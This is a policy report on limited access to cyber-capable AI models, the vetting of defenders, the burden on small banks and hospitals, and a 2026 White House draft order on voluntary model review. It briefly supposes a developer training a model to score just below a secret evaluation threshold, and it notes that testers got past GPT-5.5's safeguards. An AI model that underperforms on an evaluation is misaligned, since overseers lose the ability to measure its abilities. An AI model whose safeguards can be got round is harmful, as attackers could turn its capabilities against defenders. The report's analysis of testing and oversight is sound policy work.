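| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, under stricter checks and monitoring | Specialized work such as authorized test attacks |

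OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. It didn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test, and it recommended the middle access level for most teams. Even users at the top level could not get help with stealing passwords or writing malware.

A source told Axios in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI had already found the two companies' models close when it tested GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was open to anyone two weeks before the Cyber version appeared, though it refused some requests. The May 7 release therefore let a small group of defenders use an already available capability with fewer restrictions.

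GPT-5.4-Cyber was slightly different. OpenAI trained it to refuse less and to have some additional skills, including analysing a finished program without its source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). That skill is useful to a bank, which buys many programs whose source code it never sees.

By April 16, the large banks Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank had also joined this programme, as had the asset manager BlackRock, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI's rules were more open than Anthropic's, but six of the first seven banks it named reportedly had Mythos Preview too.

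OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for groups that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure, and noted that many organizations have no security team on duty at night. The first credits went to four security specialists, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, rather than to small institutions, though the specialists' work may well protect those institutions.

### Withholding a model or vetting its users

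Anthropic's best argument for withholding Mythos Preview is that refusals are unreliable. AISI's testers had got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, but people can't do that with a model they can't access. Withholding Mythos Preview also gives Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers time to fix flaws that anyone with a subscription could otherwise use it to find, and their fixes protect people outside Project Glasswing too.

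But how much time restricting access gives defenders depends on how far the model is ahead of those already available. Once GPT-5.5 was on the market, withholding Mythos Preview protected people mainly against attacks that Mythos Preview could carry out and GPT-5.5 could not, probably the harder exploits. Defenders outside the programme also had to do without those capabilities.

OpenAI objected to hand-picking who gets access, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI preferred published criteria and identity checks, which it could partly automate and so apply to far more people. Anthropic had about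 200 partners after the June expansion, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Vetting can fail because an identity check confirms who is applying but not what they will do, and because a criminal can steal an approved user's account. OpenAI tried to reduce the risk of theft by requiring individual users of its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection from June 1. It also warned that it might limit access for customers whose activity it could not see, such as those who did not let it keep their data. Banks may be reluctant to leave a record of their weaknesses with an outside company, so this condition could deter some of the users OpenAI wanted.

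A more basic problem is that vetting only controls access to the permissive versions. Everyone, including attackers, can use GPT-5.5, and the only barrier attackers face there is the safeguards that AISI broke. IMF staff quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) thought OpenAI's approach assumed that vulnerabilities and attacks would grow and tried to equip defenders faster. That is a reasonable bet if defenders can quickly act on what they find, but a worse one for an organization that takes months to install a patch.

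The companies' access policies differed less than their statements suggested. OpenAI also chose who got its most permissive model, starting with security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. In mid-April it wasn't offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, except for a copy it gave CAISI to test. By May, Anthropic had a programme that relaxed some safeguards on its public models for verified security professionals. In October it expanded the programme to three levels that professionals can apply for, and moved Project Glasswing's members into one of them.

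Briefly withholding a model seems justified when it is clearly ahead of anything on the market, particularly if the first users are the companies that can fix software for everyone else. Once a rival releases something similar, the case for a closed list is much weaker. Anthropic was close to that point by late April 2026, but the White House wanted to keep the list short.

### Small institutions without access

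On April 15, ICBA (2026), the trade association for America's community banks, wrote that it had raised their concerns with the Treasury, the White House and members of Project Glasswing. It had also set up an advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states to work out what community banks could do for themselves.

Smaller banks would have had trouble using Mythos Preview even if they had been invited. It costs five times as much as Anthropic's public Opus 4.7, and one of Reuters' sources said these banks also lacked the processing power to use it. Many community banks also have nobody with the skills it requires. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, one of the launch partners, said a team of specialists spent an entire weekend working out how to use the model before they started looking for bugs.

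Banks also have to fix the weaknesses the model finds. Reuters' sources said Mythos Preview was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-risk weaknesses at the big banks, and was very good at combining several of them into a serious one. The banks were making fixes in days that had previously taken weeks, and might have to take systems offline more often to do so. A senior credit official at a Midwestern community bank told ProSight that the biggest institutions could deal with the problem with their own systems and resources, and expected community banks to take a different approach. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, thought most institutions had nothing in place to handle so many findings.

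Hospitals had much the same difficulty while also caring for patients. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, complained that health care seemed to be missing from Anthropic's partner list, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Hospitals work on thin or negative margins and can't easily switch off a records system to update it. Some of their older equipment no longer gets patches.

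Rural hospitals have even less to spend. The United States has more than 2,000 of them, many short of money and staff, according to Health-ISAC's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses*. Local utilities were also largely outside the programme. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and health care had not been well represented among its first partners, and said the new group covered them. But a town's water company is unlikely to qualify, because Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

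Institutions without access could still benefit indirectly. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Windows, a community bank can install the patch without using the model. Broadridge, which provides technology to much of the financial industry, joined in June, so its customers could benefit in the same way. Large banks were also telling smaller ones what they had found, which became easier after Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May.

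A patch protects only those who install it. JPMorgan could search its own systems, learn about a weakness early and put hundreds of people to work on it. A small bank with the same weakness might first hear of it when the patch came out, at the same time as attackers. If the bank then took a month to install the patch, it may be worse off during that month than if nobody had found the flaw. The more flaws the partners found and fixed, the more often small institutions, with fewer staff, would have to install patches before attackers exploited the flaws.

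Neither company could do much about this by admitting more users. Small institutions needed someone to tell them which patches were urgent, money or staff to install them, and suppliers who were among the first to get new models. A government can organize these things. The order Trump signed on June 2 directs officials to make security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate", easier to get for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

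## How the White House came to draft a review order

On May 6, 2026, one of Trump's top economic advisers suggested that new AI models should have to pass a safety check before release, as new drugs do. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was drafting an order with no such requirement. Under the draft that leaked on May 20, developers would submit their models for review voluntarily.

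### From the first meetings to the leaks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos Preview could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy, but she was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that she and other senior officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April and discussed the model. Trump, who in February had ordered agencies to drop the company, told CNBC, "I think we'll get along with them just fine."

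David Sacks, the White House's leading advocate of deregulating AI, left his job running its AI policy in March, though he still co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Wiles and Bessent told associates that they would take a more active part in AI policy, according to a New York Times report summarized in AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026).

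In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). White House officials also told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of their plans.

Sean Cairncross's cyber office kept meeting the big AI companies over the following weeks, and the companies told the office what wording they could not accept. The office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report. A source said the draft never went through the inter-agency process, in which departments comment on each other's plans. If so,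 OpenAI and Google may have had more say in the wording than some federal departments.

The plans became public on May 4, when the Times reported that the White House was considering a working group of officials and technology executives to study ways to review models. On May 5, POLITICO reported that companies might have to go through the government before releasing a model. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order and that future models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, so the remark alarmed the industry.

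The White House began to back away that evening. Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". On May 7, a senior official said only "one or two people" were intent on regulation, according to POLITICO's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). On May 8, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that would bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyber threats. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

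Officials had probably been working on a voluntary version before Hassett spoke, since two days is little time to change course and write a new draft. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published the day before his interview, cited a Times report that some officials wanted the first look at new models without the power to block them.

The order then stalled. On May 13, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) attributed the delay to disagreement among officials and Trump's upcoming summit with China's president in Beijing. One industry source thought the administration might wait for the summit's outcome before deciding anything.

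On May 19, the cyber office briefed companies on the planned order. PYMNTS's *White House Wants to Review AI Models Before Roll Out* summarizes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI attended, along with cloud, chip and security companies and some banks. The Information's report relied on unnamed sources and is the only evidence that banks attended.

By the next day, Reuters' *Trump Weighs AI Oversight Order As MAGA Allies Sound Alarm* reported that the order would ask developers to show certain models to the government before release and to give operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, early access.

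### Approval, contracts or voluntary review

The strictest option was to require government approval before a model could be released. In *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the conservative Daily Signal that some officials wanted mandatory vetting of all new models. Hassett came closest to calling for this in public. POLITICO's sources said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Undersecretary Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos Preview, mainly to keep China from getting them. But restricting who may have a model is different from testing whether it is safe to release, and it is unclear whether either man wanted the FDA-style system that Hassett described.

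Other officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, according to *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026). This would have been easier to enforce, because the government can set terms for what it buys. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI oversight, urged Trump to go further. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed that companies should have to complete an evaluation and receive approval for release to qualify for federal contracts.

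This comes close to mandatory approval for a company that sells a lot to the government. But it would have given the government less influence over Anthropic, whose model had prompted the discussion, because of Trump's February ban on the company's products.

Wiles and Bessent favoured voluntary review, according to POLITICO's sources. It would give the government an early look at new models without delaying their release. Bessent said publicly that there was "a very important calculus here between innovation and safety".

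Sacks wanted to rule out any compulsion. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for wording against mandatory licensing, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The draft leaked in May already contained such a clause. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the United States needed to strengthen its own systems now.

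His argument is a good reason to doubt that reviewing American models could keep such abilities from attackers for long. It is a much weaker objection to a waiting period, because letting banks and software makers use a new model to find flaws in their software first is one way to strengthen American systems.

Opponents of mandatory approval had two other strong arguments. Daniel Castro, who heads a think tank funded by companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, warned that if the government approved one company's model and not a competitor's, the competitor could lose weeks or months of sales. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that critics also feared the administration would use approval to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours. This worry was realistic because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Americans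 for Responsible Innovation, which supported review, suggested keeping reviewers out of decisions about a developer's models if their agency was in a dispute with that developer.

The draft made review voluntary and, according to *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026), put off deciding what to do if a test showed that a model was dangerous. A senior White House official said all the companies had promised to take part. But Axios had reported in early May that they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures, and a clause ruling out mandatory licensing makes the threat of such measures less credible.

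### Which agency would do the testing

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements to examine models from the leading developers. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Cairncross proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted. The Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person describing the struggle as a "knife fight".

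On May 8, CAISI took down a web page announcing its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, three days after publishing it. A source told Axios that staff were told to remove the page but not why. The Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record.

The intelligence agencies had expertise in hacking, and the NSA was already testing Mythos Preview. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agencies early access, but he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). One official told POLITICO that part of the aim was to let the agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China knew what the models could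 do.

An intelligence agency that uses a model to find a software flaw may want to exploit it against a foreign target before telling the software's makers, while a bank running the same software needs a patch as soon as possible. Industry advocates told Reuters that they wanted CAISI to take the lead and that companies were willing to work with its scientists voluntarily.

According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, the leaked draft said several agencies, including the NSA, Cairncross's office and CISA, would help decide which models needed review, and the NSA would run the classified tests. Görgen objected that the public would not learn the results because a spy agency's evaluations are secret.

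The Treasury did not oversee AI testing, but Bessent wanted banks included in whatever the White House decided. Financial companies attended White House meetings in the first week of May, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. By June, a new dispute over Anthropic had worsened their relationship, so the report may exaggerate their friction in May.

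### Pressure from Trump's supporters and the industry

On May 15, more than 60 of Trump's supporters sent him a letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models. The group included his former strategist Steve Bannon, the political organizer Amy Kremer and around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The letter compared powerful AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. Kremer told Reuters that calling for new regulation was "antithetical" to her politics, but that the people running AI companies could not be trusted to protect the public.

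There is little sign that the letter changed the order. The letter came a week after Bloomberg reported that the draft omitted mandatory approval, and the version that leaked five days later was still voluntary. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval by the time Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported the letter on May 18.

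Polls suggested that most voters agreed with the signatories about testing. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans on May 7. It found that 82 percent of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet models and 4 percent opposed it. Among Trump voters, 90 percent supported it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, found that 77 percent supported government testing before release. Given two quotations to choose between, 71 percent chose Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" and 12 percent chose Sacks's view that "we've got to let the private sector cook." A third poll, by the Future of Life Institute, put support among Republican voters at 79 percent, but it came out on May 22, after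 the draft had leaked, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

All three organizations wanted more oversight of AI. Staff from the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute had also signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The quotations chosen for the Morning Consult poll also favoured Bessent, since few people would oppose safety.

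A more useful question in that poll offered three options for overseeing advanced AI: independent testing required by law, voluntary testing by the companies, or no testing standards. The legal requirement got 71 percent. The choices did not include voluntary testing by the government, which was the approach in the White House's draft. The poll is good evidence that Republican voters didn't trust the companies to check themselves, but it doesn't show whether the draft would have satisfied them.

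Reuters reported that Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed mandatory requirements, and that technology executives were among Trump's largest donors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit often aligned with the industry, argued that holding models back might bring a short-term advantage but would not keep the technology from enemies in the long run.

The industry was divided. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the company had called for some version of CAISI's testing to become "sort of a required thing" nationally (Seddiq, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*). Such a rule would be less of a burden for companies that already submit their models for testing.

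### Fourteen days or ninety

Press accounts differed on the length of the review period. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* reported that developers would share their models at least 90 days before release. The Information reported up to 90 days, as did POLITICO in a story by Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Under Axios' version, every model under review would wait at least three months, while under the other, a company could comply by handing over its model a week before launch.

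AI companies lobbied for two weeks, according to The Information's sources. They had a commercial reason, because GPT-5.5 was so close behind Mythos Preview that a company holding back a finished model for 90 days could be overtaken by a competitor before launch.

Two weeks might be enough for government testers to measure what a model can do, but it would leave banks little time to act on the flaws the model found. Open-source maintainers needed about two weeks even for the serious flaws they did patch, so a bank might receive a patch on the day the model went on sale and still have to test and install it. Ninety days would allow time for both, and matched the usual disclosure deadline.

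### Whether the new models caused the shift

Hassett gave the clearest public evidence that Mythos Preview had changed the administration's thinking. On May 6, he called the model "the first of them" and said the government had to "build a system" for such models. He said officials and companies had scrambled to test it before its release. The next day, Michael, the Pentagon official, spoke of a "Mythos moment". He said the government had to work out how to fix vulnerable systems because such models were coming "one way or the other".

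Other senior figures spoke more generally. Wiles's post on X mentioned cybersecurity but no particular model, and Sacks talked about Chinese models. According to a question in the Morning Consult poll, Trump had told Fox News that AI needed safeguards to stop uncontrolled agents from undermining the financial system or the economy. White House officials repeatedly told reporters that discussion of possible orders was "speculation". In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said that AI raises new cyber and national security considerations as it becomes more capable.

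Reporters' unnamed sources made the link more directly. According to AFP, the Times called Mythos Preview the immediate catalyst. Mitchell's sources said officials wanted a firmer approach because they had become more aware of the risks from models like it and feared AI-enabled attacks before the November midterm elections.

Reuters and Axios also credited GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI opened that model to defenders on May 7, three days after the first reports of a possible order. Officials could have known about it earlier, since OpenAI was working with the White House on how to deploy it, and it may have added to the pressure. But it is a poor explanation for a change that was under way in April. GPT-5.5 itself is a better one, because its release that month showed that Anthropic's model would soon have competitors.

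Some of the work had started before either model appeared. A source told Axios that work on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI used by federal, state and local governments had begun before Mythos Preview. Claims Journal reported that Anthropic's announcement accelerated existing efforts to shape AI policy. Sacks's departure in March, before the announcement, also made room for Wiles and Bessent.

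Officials had political and military motives too. The Times' sources said the White House wanted to avoid blame for a devastating AI-enabled attack and was considering whether new models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Voters were worried about AI's effects on jobs, energy costs and mental health. An industry source told Mitchell that talk of vetting had made Democrats more willing to negotiate over the administration's proposed national AI law.

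Most of these motives could have produced some kind of AI order without Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is the most likely reason the White House took up review before release within a month of Anthropic's announcement, and why it concentrated on software flaws when voters were also worried about jobs and energy costs. Bessent's concern about the financial sector helped bring the model to Wiles's attention.

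## What the May draft said and what it offered banks

After Trump postponed the signing on May 21, POLITICO and then Gizmodo published the text he had been due to sign. The draft was seven pages long, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), and much of it directed federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. The passages on reviewing AI models and fixing software flaws were short and left most details to officials, and the word "banks" appeared once in the draft.

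### From a developer's question to early access

Under the draft, a company could start a review by asking the government whether a model it was developing was a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber abilities pass a set threshold. The government would answer with the help of a classified test, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have 60 days to develop. The draft did not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, though it required the three agencies to consult the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

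The NSA's director would make the decision after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Read strictly, the text published by Gizmodo lets the NSA's director set the threshold. It names nobody to decide whether a particular model passes it, though the director would probably have done that too.

If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 90 days. Officials would have to keep the model confidential, protect it from hackers and disloyal insiders, and respect the company's intellectual property. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), a former federal official who had seen the draft said the aim was more thorough testing. The official said companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations and explained what they expected a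 model to do, but the government now felt ready to test the model by itself.

The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" together. These organizations would get the model early, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

A developer could have declined at any point, and could have released a model even if the test showed it was dangerous. The draft barred officials from using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so Quartz (2026) was wrong to report that the order would have required companies to give officials access. Congress or a later order could still have created a licensing system.

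### When the 90 days ran

Before the leak, Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw described the 90 days in Reuters as a wait before public release, and Axios and The Information had versions of the same account. Under the leaked text, the government would instead have the model for up to 90 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.

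Suppose a developer had handed an imaginary model to the government on September 1, 2026, and the government had used the full 90 days.

| Date | Under the leaked text | As the press described it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | Government gets the model | Government gets the model |
| September 2 to November 29 | Only the government has early access | Banks and other operators might get access too |
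| November 30 | Trusted partners can get the model | Public can get the model |
| January 11, 2027 | Public can get the model, if the developer chooses this date | Model already public |

The January date is arbitrary because the draft left the timing of public release to the developer. The draft also set no minimum head start for the trusted partners, so it could have been six weeks or one day.

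Under the version described in the press, banks could have spent part of the 90 days finding and patching flaws in their own systems. Under the leaked text, they would have had to wait until the government's 90 days ended, so a shorter government window would have helped them, provided that the developer didn't bring its public release forward by the same amount. The June order cut the window to 30 days. Banks might still have received some patches during the 90 days if government testers found flaws and reported them to the software's makers, but the draft didn't require testers to do either.

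In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accepted that the wait would be costly for developers. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model that might be waiting at once, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But they thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported another uncertainty, which was whether a company could share a model with allied countries during the 90 days. If officials had counted Britain's AISI, which tests models, as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have had to wait three months for the next model like Mythos Preview.

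### Community banks and trusted partners

Only the instruction to CISA mentioned banks by name. The agency and its parent department had 30 days to issue directives and guidance on several subjects, including easier access to cybersecurity tools and services for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

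The draft did not explain when a model would be appropriate, who would pay for it, or how CISA could persuade a company to supply it. Free scanning of a bank's systems would also have satisfied the wording. The order Trump signed in June kept this instruction, which the White House summarized at the signing as access to "AI-enabled cybersecurity tools and services," without mentioning models. American Banker's headline, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, claimed much more than the order's text. The article itself more carefully described an instruction to help small banks get access.

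Large banks had a better chance of getting a model as trusted partners, since that arrangement was meant to protect critical infrastructure. But the draft did not define "trusted partner" or give criteria for choosing one. The developer and the government could have picked JPMorgan, or only software makers and security firms, whose fixes would have reached banks indirectly.

Press reports made this sound more definite. A source told Freifeld and colleagues that developers would be asked to give infrastructure providers "such as banks" access before the public, and CyberScoop described access for security testers in finance and health care. These accounts may combine two provisions, one that names community banks without promising early access and another that offers early access but doesn't mention banks. The sources may also have been describing how officials planned to use the order. The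 text gave no bank a right to a model, and a standard closing clause said the order created no rights enforceable against the government.

The draft also did not name Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its review process was for models still under development, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already released these two to selected users. The NSA might still have classed Mythos Preview as a covered frontier model. CISA could then have tried to help community banks get access to it, but Anthropic would have had to agree.

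### How the clearinghouse was to work

The draft gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a body to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. The Treasury would consult Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily.

The draft described the clearinghouse's work in a single sentence, starting with a duty to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for vulnerabilities. In practice, this would mean agreeing on who searches which software. Otherwise, several banks and AI companies might scan the same open-source program and each report the same flaw to the program's maintainers.

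The clearinghouse would also look for flaws itself and check that they are real. Mythos Preview produced false alarms and inflated severity ratings, so this checking could have spared overloaded maintainers many reports.

The clearinghouse would next set priorities for fixing the flaws. A moderate flaw in a payment program that hundreds of banks use might deserve attention before a critical one in a program that hardly anyone runs. A body that hears from many banks could see this more easily than a single maintainer. Finally, the clearinghouse would coordinate the distribution of patches, which might have been the most useful part of the draft for a small bank without an AI model.

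The draft gave the clearinghouse no power to make a company write a patch or a bank install one. It also left open who could see the list of unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to an attacker, and whether the NSA could keep a flaw secret to use against a foreign target.

Another weakness was that the draft offered maintainers no money to patch flaws, though they already had more reported flaws than they could quickly patch. It told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would add to the backlog.

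When the clearinghouse reappeared in the June order with voluntary participation, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a hearing that "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Compulsory membership could have brought in banks that would rather not reveal their weaknesses, but it would have done little about the shortage of volunteers to fix open-source software.

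The Internet Governance Project (2026) wrote that speakers at a June panel widely agreed that such a body was needed, because organizations were struggling to process dozens of new vulnerabilities a day.

### How far bank concerns shaped the text

The Treasury's role is the best evidence that worries about banks influenced the draft. The department would lead the clearinghouse and help design both the classified test and the arrangements for sharing models. The draft included no explanation for these roles.

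Semafor's unnamed sources said Treasury Secretary Bessent sought a more active role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic. According to Semafor, Bessent then helped shape the order.

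Other reports fit this account. POLITICO (2026) reported in mid-May that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan had told Bessent he was concerned about how slowly the government was responding to AI threats to critical infrastructure. In *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) wrote that Bessent had an "outsize role" in creating the policy. Their sources said he was impatient with Cairncross partly because of the risk to the financial system.

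But a source who spoke to Freifeld and colleagues credited the order to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Cairncross, with input from AI companies. The source did not list Bessent or the banks. The source may have been thinking only of White House staff, but the omission is a reason not to treat the draft as Bessent's work.

The only explanation from a named official came after the signing. On June 3, a congressman asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA, part of his department, was not leading the clearinghouse. Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved "financial gain", according to FedScoop. His answer suggests that officials had financial crime in mind, but it doesn't show that banks asked for the arrangement.

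The mention of community banks looks more like the result of lobbying. ICBA, their trade association, had lobbied the administration since April, and on May 14 it and nine other associations sent officials a plan. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) calls for voluntary cooperation among AI companies, government and infrastructure operators, including joint testing of advanced models.

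After the June signing, ICBA's president, Rebeca Romero Rainey, thanked the administration for recognizing community banks and "adopting elements of our joint AI action plan", American Banker reported. She counted the clearinghouse among ICBA's proposals. The published letter never uses the word "clearinghouse", and it mentions community banks only as part of ICBA's name. It does call for better coordination between government and industry, and it refers to more specific proposals that the associations wanted to discuss with officials, which may have included the clearinghouse. But Cairncross's office was already briefing companies on the order five days after the letter, so if ICBA influenced the wording, it more likely did so through its meetings since April than through the letter.

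Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne noted that the clearinghouse "mirrors" a proposal in the administration's AI Action Plan for a centre to share information about AI threats. The White House published that plan in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Officials therefore had the idea before the announcement, though concern about banks may explain why they gave the clearinghouse to the Treasury.

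Banks reportedly attended the May 19 briefing, but this is weaker evidence because by then the White House was mostly explaining an order it had already written.

Together, the reports make it likely that banks' warnings helped draw Bessent into AI policy and that his involvement gave the Treasury its role. Any link between a bank's request and a particular line of the draft remains an inference. Earlier versions might settle the matter by showing when community banks and the Treasury first appeared, but the first draft doesn't seem to be public. According to POLITICO, other agencies resisted it so strongly that officials effectively scrapped it.

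### Objections to the design

Much of the legal commentary is about the June order, but it mostly applies to the draft too. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable differences between the texts: the shorter government window and an added role for the commerce secretary.

A common objection was that the threshold is secret. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model counts. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, warned that a developer who disagrees with the answer has few ways to challenge it, since the evidence is classified and there is no defined standard. The secrecy would also keep banks from knowing which new models the government considered dangerous.

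It was reasonable to keep the test's tasks secret. Publishing them could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But neither risk explains why the government couldn't describe in general terms what a covered model can do. The draft did allow officials to share assessments with developers and researchers. The framework that officials drew up under the June order still had no clear definition of a national security risk, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

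The choice of partners was open to favouritism. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that it would give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers" and leave organizations outside the group less prepared for new attacks. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics told American Banker that even a voluntary process could favour established companies. A large bank with early access could secure its systems while a smaller competitor was still waiting for access.

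However, Anthropic had already picked its first partners by itself, and the White House had then opposed adding 70 more and published no rules for its decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an order, government access would continue through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. A formal process would have been only a small improvement on that as long as the draft contained no criteria for choosing partners.

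Early access also lets more people use a dangerous model, and outsiders had already got into Mythos Preview once. The draft required safeguards for the government's own access but not for the partners' access, leaving those to the developers.

The argument for accepting this risk is that defenders need the model before attackers have something similar. Cairncross later told a security conference that the administration wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", but acknowledged "specific security concerns", according to CyberScoop (2026). The risk is harder to justify for a bank that would search only its own systems than for a software maker, unless the bank is so large that its failure would harm many others.

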